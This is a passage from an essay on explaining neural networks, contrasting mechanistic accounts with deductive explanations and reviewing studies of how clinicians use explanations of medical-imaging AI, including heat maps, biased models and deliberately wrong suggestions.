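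Some philosophers conclude that the mechanism explains a network's behavior and that laws are irrelevant. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining a network one output or feature at a time doesn't show how the system works as a whole. They recommend the strategies of the life sciences, where researchers find a system's parts, establish what each one does, and show how they work together. A physiologist explains circulation by describing the chambers and valves of the heart, and doesn't need a law about hearts to do so. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, proposes a similar approach for networks, in which researchers divide the network into components such as neurons or circuits (groups of connected neurons), identify the function of each, and put the components back together.

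This approach avoids the DN model's trouble with direction and irrelevant premises, because the parts of a mechanism act in a certain order and each has to contribute to the result. But describing components differs less from citing laws than it seems to. "A window with four white pixels has the value 2" describes a component, but it is also a general statement that supports counterfactuals, and it follows from $L_1$'s weights. If someone gave a complete mechanistic account of how the network classified image $I$, we could deduce the output from it. Mechanists can reply that the deduction is a by-product, and that the account explains because it describes what the parts do. That seems right about relevance and direction, but deduction also lets us check whether the account is missing anything, which a diagram of parts doesn't. An account may name a convincing edge detector and texture detector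 and still fail to entail the grade, because hundreds of other filters also contributed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's (2025) position is compatible with both. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they hold that such explanations should be causal and mechanistic, describe what is actually inside the network, and be open to refutation. In related work on how to judge explanations, they regard compact proofs as promising. A compact proof is an unusually strict test of a mechanistic account, because any part of the network that the account overlooks weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount.

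## Studies of people who receive explanations

A mechanistic account of a network can support a strong proof without being useful to a radiologist. To learn whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to give it to radiologists and measure what they can do with it. Nobody seems to have done this with a full deduction of a network's output, or with a sufficient subset that a verifier has proved. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of programs that read medical images. The studies used 33 methods, most of which produce heat maps and none of which produces a deduction or a proven subset. The closest is Anchors, the sampling method whose chosen pixels often fail to guarantee the output, and only one study used it.

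*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) suggests that if a decision maker asks about a particular feature, a program could give her a minimal sufficient set that contains it. The paper's argument is mathematical and doesn't show whether the set would help her make a better decision. So far, the evidence on how such sets affect people's decisions is indirect, because it comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

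### Three tasks for a reader

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation is clear, but the answers can mislead. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of output. It is safer to call an explanation usable if it helps people do something that researchers can score:

- predict the network's output for a new image
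- spot a wrong output
- make a better diagnosis.

A deduction should help most with prediction. For example, someone who learns the nine-pixel network's rule about white squares can predict its output for any new image that has a white square. Prediction isn't one of the six outcomes that Ud Din and colleagues compare, although some of the comprehension tests they cover may include it.

A deduction is less likely to help readers spot wrong outputs, because wrong outputs also have valid deductions. The reader would have to notice that the premises cite something medically irrelevant. Researchers who study this task also need to count the correct outputs that readers reject, because otherwise a reader who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

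To test whether explanations improve diagnosis, a study has to compare a program that gives explanations with the same program without them. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw the program's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The heat map accounted for only 0.8 of the 6 percentage points gained, and its effect was not statistically significant. Of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of the heat map, 31% were for the worse.

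### Ten readers and a ResNet-50

Holmberg, who argues that a neural network contains no law in the DN sense, also tested what people can do with heat maps. His ten participants were eight undergraduates, four of whom were specialising in explainable AI, and two machine learning researchers. They looked at photographs of animals and headgear that a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, had classified. For each photograph they could open several heat maps and select the ones they found useful. The table gives each method's share of all selections, not the share of participants who found it useful.

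| Method | How it works | Animals | Headgear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer Grad-CAM | Locates important areas using a late layer | 38% | 36% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Combines Grad-CAM with pixel-level detail | 35% | 27% |
| Occlusion | Covers one square at a time and measures the effect | 19% | 29% |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the effects of many small changes to the pixels | 7% | 5% |
| Gradient SHAP | Similar, with several starting images | not used | 3% |

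If participants had found all the methods equally useful, each would have received 25% of the selections for animals and 20% for headgear. They preferred the two Grad-CAM methods because these came closest to how a person would approach the task. That resemblance makes a heat map plausible but doesn't show that it describes the network correctly. When two methods disagree, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, advises against choosing the one that fits clinical intuition, because the purpose of using them is to check the network.

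The heat maps highlighted parts of the image, and participants had to work out the reasons themselves. For example, when the network classified a Komodo dragon as a snake, the Guided Grad-CAM map highlighted the tail, and participants concluded that its shape might be responsible. In DN terms, the map suggested a particular fact, and participants supplied the general premise that the network tends to classify animals with such tails as snakes. They could have tested this premise by covering the tail and running the network again, but the heat map alone could not confirm it. Holmberg concludes that choosing the explanans "becomes subjective guesswork".

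Some of the guesses were good. When the network classified a horse as a Great Dane, two participants correctly guessed from the heat maps that it had no class for horses. A developer can use this kind of discovery.

Holmberg also asked participants to sort each animal's visible parts into necessary, sufficient and coincidental features. An elephant's trunk, for instance, might be sufficient for the class "elephant". Only one participant was even cautiously positive about the exercise, and others found it puzzling or uncomfortable because the answers seemed subjective. A verifier would remove some of the subjectivity, since whether a set of pixels is sufficient is a matter of fact, but someone would still have to decide whether those pixels show a trunk.

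Ten participants are enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure how common it is. If seven of ten people prefer a method, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such people who would prefer it runs from about 35% to 93%. Most of the participants were also students at one university. Each rated several images, so the selections are not independent. Holmberg claims only that participants found some methods more useful than others for these images. He did not measure whether any method helped them predict outputs or catch mistakes.

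### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The largest of the mammography experiments did measure mistakes. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to assess 15 mammography examinations. The radiologists rated each breast from 1 to 5 on the BI-RADS scale for suspicion of cancer, which is separate from the density scale, and made 2,760 decisions in total. They could see a suggestion for each breast that supposedly came from an AI system, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

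In one of the two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to see the AI's suggestion alone, the suggestion with a heat map, or the suggestion with a heat map and a list of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass. In the other, everyone had access to all of this information, and some radiologists first watched a video that praised AI, criticised it or did both. In all conditions, the radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos did much to reduce the influence of wrong suggestions.

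The researchers made up the suggestions, and a senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, so there was no network to explain. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists respond to something that looks like an explanation, whether or not it is true. It was also a hard test, because six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one point, and a radiologist can easily accept an error that small.

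Other breast-imaging studies are more favourable but don't isolate the effect of the explanation. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* had only four readers and 200 images of suspicious lesions, and Ud Din and colleagues consider its risk of bias high. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, nine radiologists first read the scans unaided, then received similar stored cases, contribution scores and the program's estimate of the risk of cancer all at once, so any improvement could have come from the estimate alone.

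### A biased model that showed its bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

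Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes the trial's main results. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4% higher than without AI. With biased predictions it was 11.3% lower, and explanations did not undo the harm. The 4.4% gain doesn't show that explanations help, because it combines their effect with that of the predictions. The result for the biased model is more informative because the explanations should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

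The review for radiologists distinguishes a plausible explanation, which fits what a clinician expects, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. In the Michigan trial, the explanations correctly showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, but clinicians still didn't regain their accuracy. This result matters more for deductions than the failure of a hand-drawn heat map does, because a deduction with true premises would also be faithful, and readers might overlook an irrelevant premise in the same way. The clinicians may not have known how to read the highlighted areas, in which case a sentence such as "the model relied on bone density" might have worked better. The trial tested only pictures, so it can't show whether a sentence would have helped.

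### What the reviews count

Results from other trials are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that wasn't limited to imaging, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies and made no difference in six. In the other two, performance was worse with explanations than with the same kind of help without them.

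Ud Din and colleagues report more positive results. Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 (68%) found a benefit. But some of these compared a program that gave explanations with no program at all, so the measured benefit includes any effect of the prediction itself. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and about 60% had a high risk of bias. Only six directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose, and two of those found that explanations helped. In one of the others, clinicians followed 86% of the program's predictions, even when these were deliberately wrong.

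A study that includes only correct predictions can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so any explanation that made people trust the advice more would have raised their accuracy. More confidence is not always a good sign. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists looked for nodules on lung scans, and the type of AI output they saw made no significant difference to their assessments. But their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82 cases after they saw the program's recommendations, and it rose in 75 of them.

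Explanations that invite comparison have had more promising results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a randomised study of 118 people that compared counterfactual images with two heat-map methods. Counterfactual images show how an image would have to change to get a different output, and they scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and the results don't show that they made better diagnoses. Still, the finding is encouraging for proven subsets, because their counterexamples are similar to counterfactual images, though often unrealistic.

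### When clinicians get more explanation

A full deduction is far longer than any explanation in these trials, so it would help to know how the amount of explanation affects readers. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, with ten images in each condition. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the program's classification of each image, and then received more information in each later condition. With the classification alone, they were right about 74% of the time. The table compares the later conditions with this one.

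| Information added to the class | Accuracy | Understandability (5-point scale) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each class | +0.5 points | −0.29 | +21% |
| Probabilities and tumour location | −7.3 points | −0.11 | +3% |
| Probabilities and location with two levels of confidence | −6.8 points | −0.46 | +55% |

Both drops in accuracy are statistically significant, as are the lower understandability and longer decision time in the last row. The other differences could be due to chance. People did better with every version of the program than they did alone, and the simplest version had the best results overall.

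Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that designers should be careful about adding explanations. The advice is sensible, but their design can't show that the extra information caused the drop. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so fatigue would also have affected the later ones most. The drop of 7.3 points amounts to about 20 of 280 decisions. In the condition with the drop, clinicians agreed with the program about as much as they had when they saw only the class. If the images differed between conditions, the program may have made more mistakes on the ten images in that condition. Random ordering would have removed most of these doubts.

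The finding about time is easier to believe, since tired readers don't obviously slow down by half and the last condition gave them more to look at. It is also the finding most relevant to deductions. The longest explanation in the study consisted of a class, three percentages and a shaded picture. A sufficient subset of several hundred pixels and the 33 weights and 11 similarity scores of Barnett and colleagues' network each contain far more information. But the study added different kinds of information at each step, so it doesn't measure what happens when an argument of one kind gets longer. To measure that, researchers would have to vary only the number of premises.

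### Testing validity itself

None of these studies varied whether the output followed from the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* came closest. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to create false explanations, and didn't tell the clinicians who received them. This tests whether the truth of an explanation matters to readers. A test of validity would have to compare true explanations that entail the output with true explanations that don't.

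The nine-pixel network provides a suitable pair. With black-and-white images, both of these explanations of image $I$'s class are true:

- The network puts every image with a two-by-two white square in "dense", and this image has one.
- Every image that the network puts in "dense" has at least four white pixels, and this image has four.

The two explanations are about equally long, but only the one about the square entails the output. An image with four white corners also has four white pixels, and the network classifies it as "not dense".

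Readers scored on new images might still do better with the invalid explanation, even though it doesn't entail the output they asked about. It lets them predict the output for 130 of the 512 possible images, because any image with three or fewer white pixels is "not dense". With the statement about squares, they can predict only 95. Researchers would need to match the two explanations for how many new images they cover, as well as for length and truth.

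Without such an experiment, the poor results for heat maps provide little evidence about deductions. The class a network assigns can't be deduced from an ordinary heat map, so readers who failed to predict or question an output may have lacked the information they needed. A short deduction would give them that information. But the Michigan trial suggests that readers can fail to act on a correct clue in front of them.

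It may also be a mistake to judge deductions by whether clinicians can use them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes understanding a model, which computer scientists usually want, from understanding the subject it models, which experts in that subject want. A deduction of the output provides the first kind of understanding. Ud Din and colleagues included only studies with healthcare professionals, so their review has no evidence about engineers or auditors, who have different questions and can use a program to check a proof without reading it.

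Technicians place small lead letters beside the breast to show which side is being imaged, and these appear in the mammogram. An auditor who wants to be sure that the letters don't influence the density grade could use a verifier to try to prove that a mammogram's grade stays the same whatever the pixels in that area are. This takes one query instead of one for every pixel, although even one may be too hard if the classifier is a ResNet-18. If the proof succeeded, patients and radiologists would benefit from it without having to read it.

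An auditor hardly needs a deduction to find simpler faults. A checksum shows whether a hospital has installed the right weights, and running the same image on two machines shows whether their outputs match. A fair test would give engineers several copies of the density network, some with planted faults, and compare how many faults they find using proofs with how many they find using these ordinary checks.
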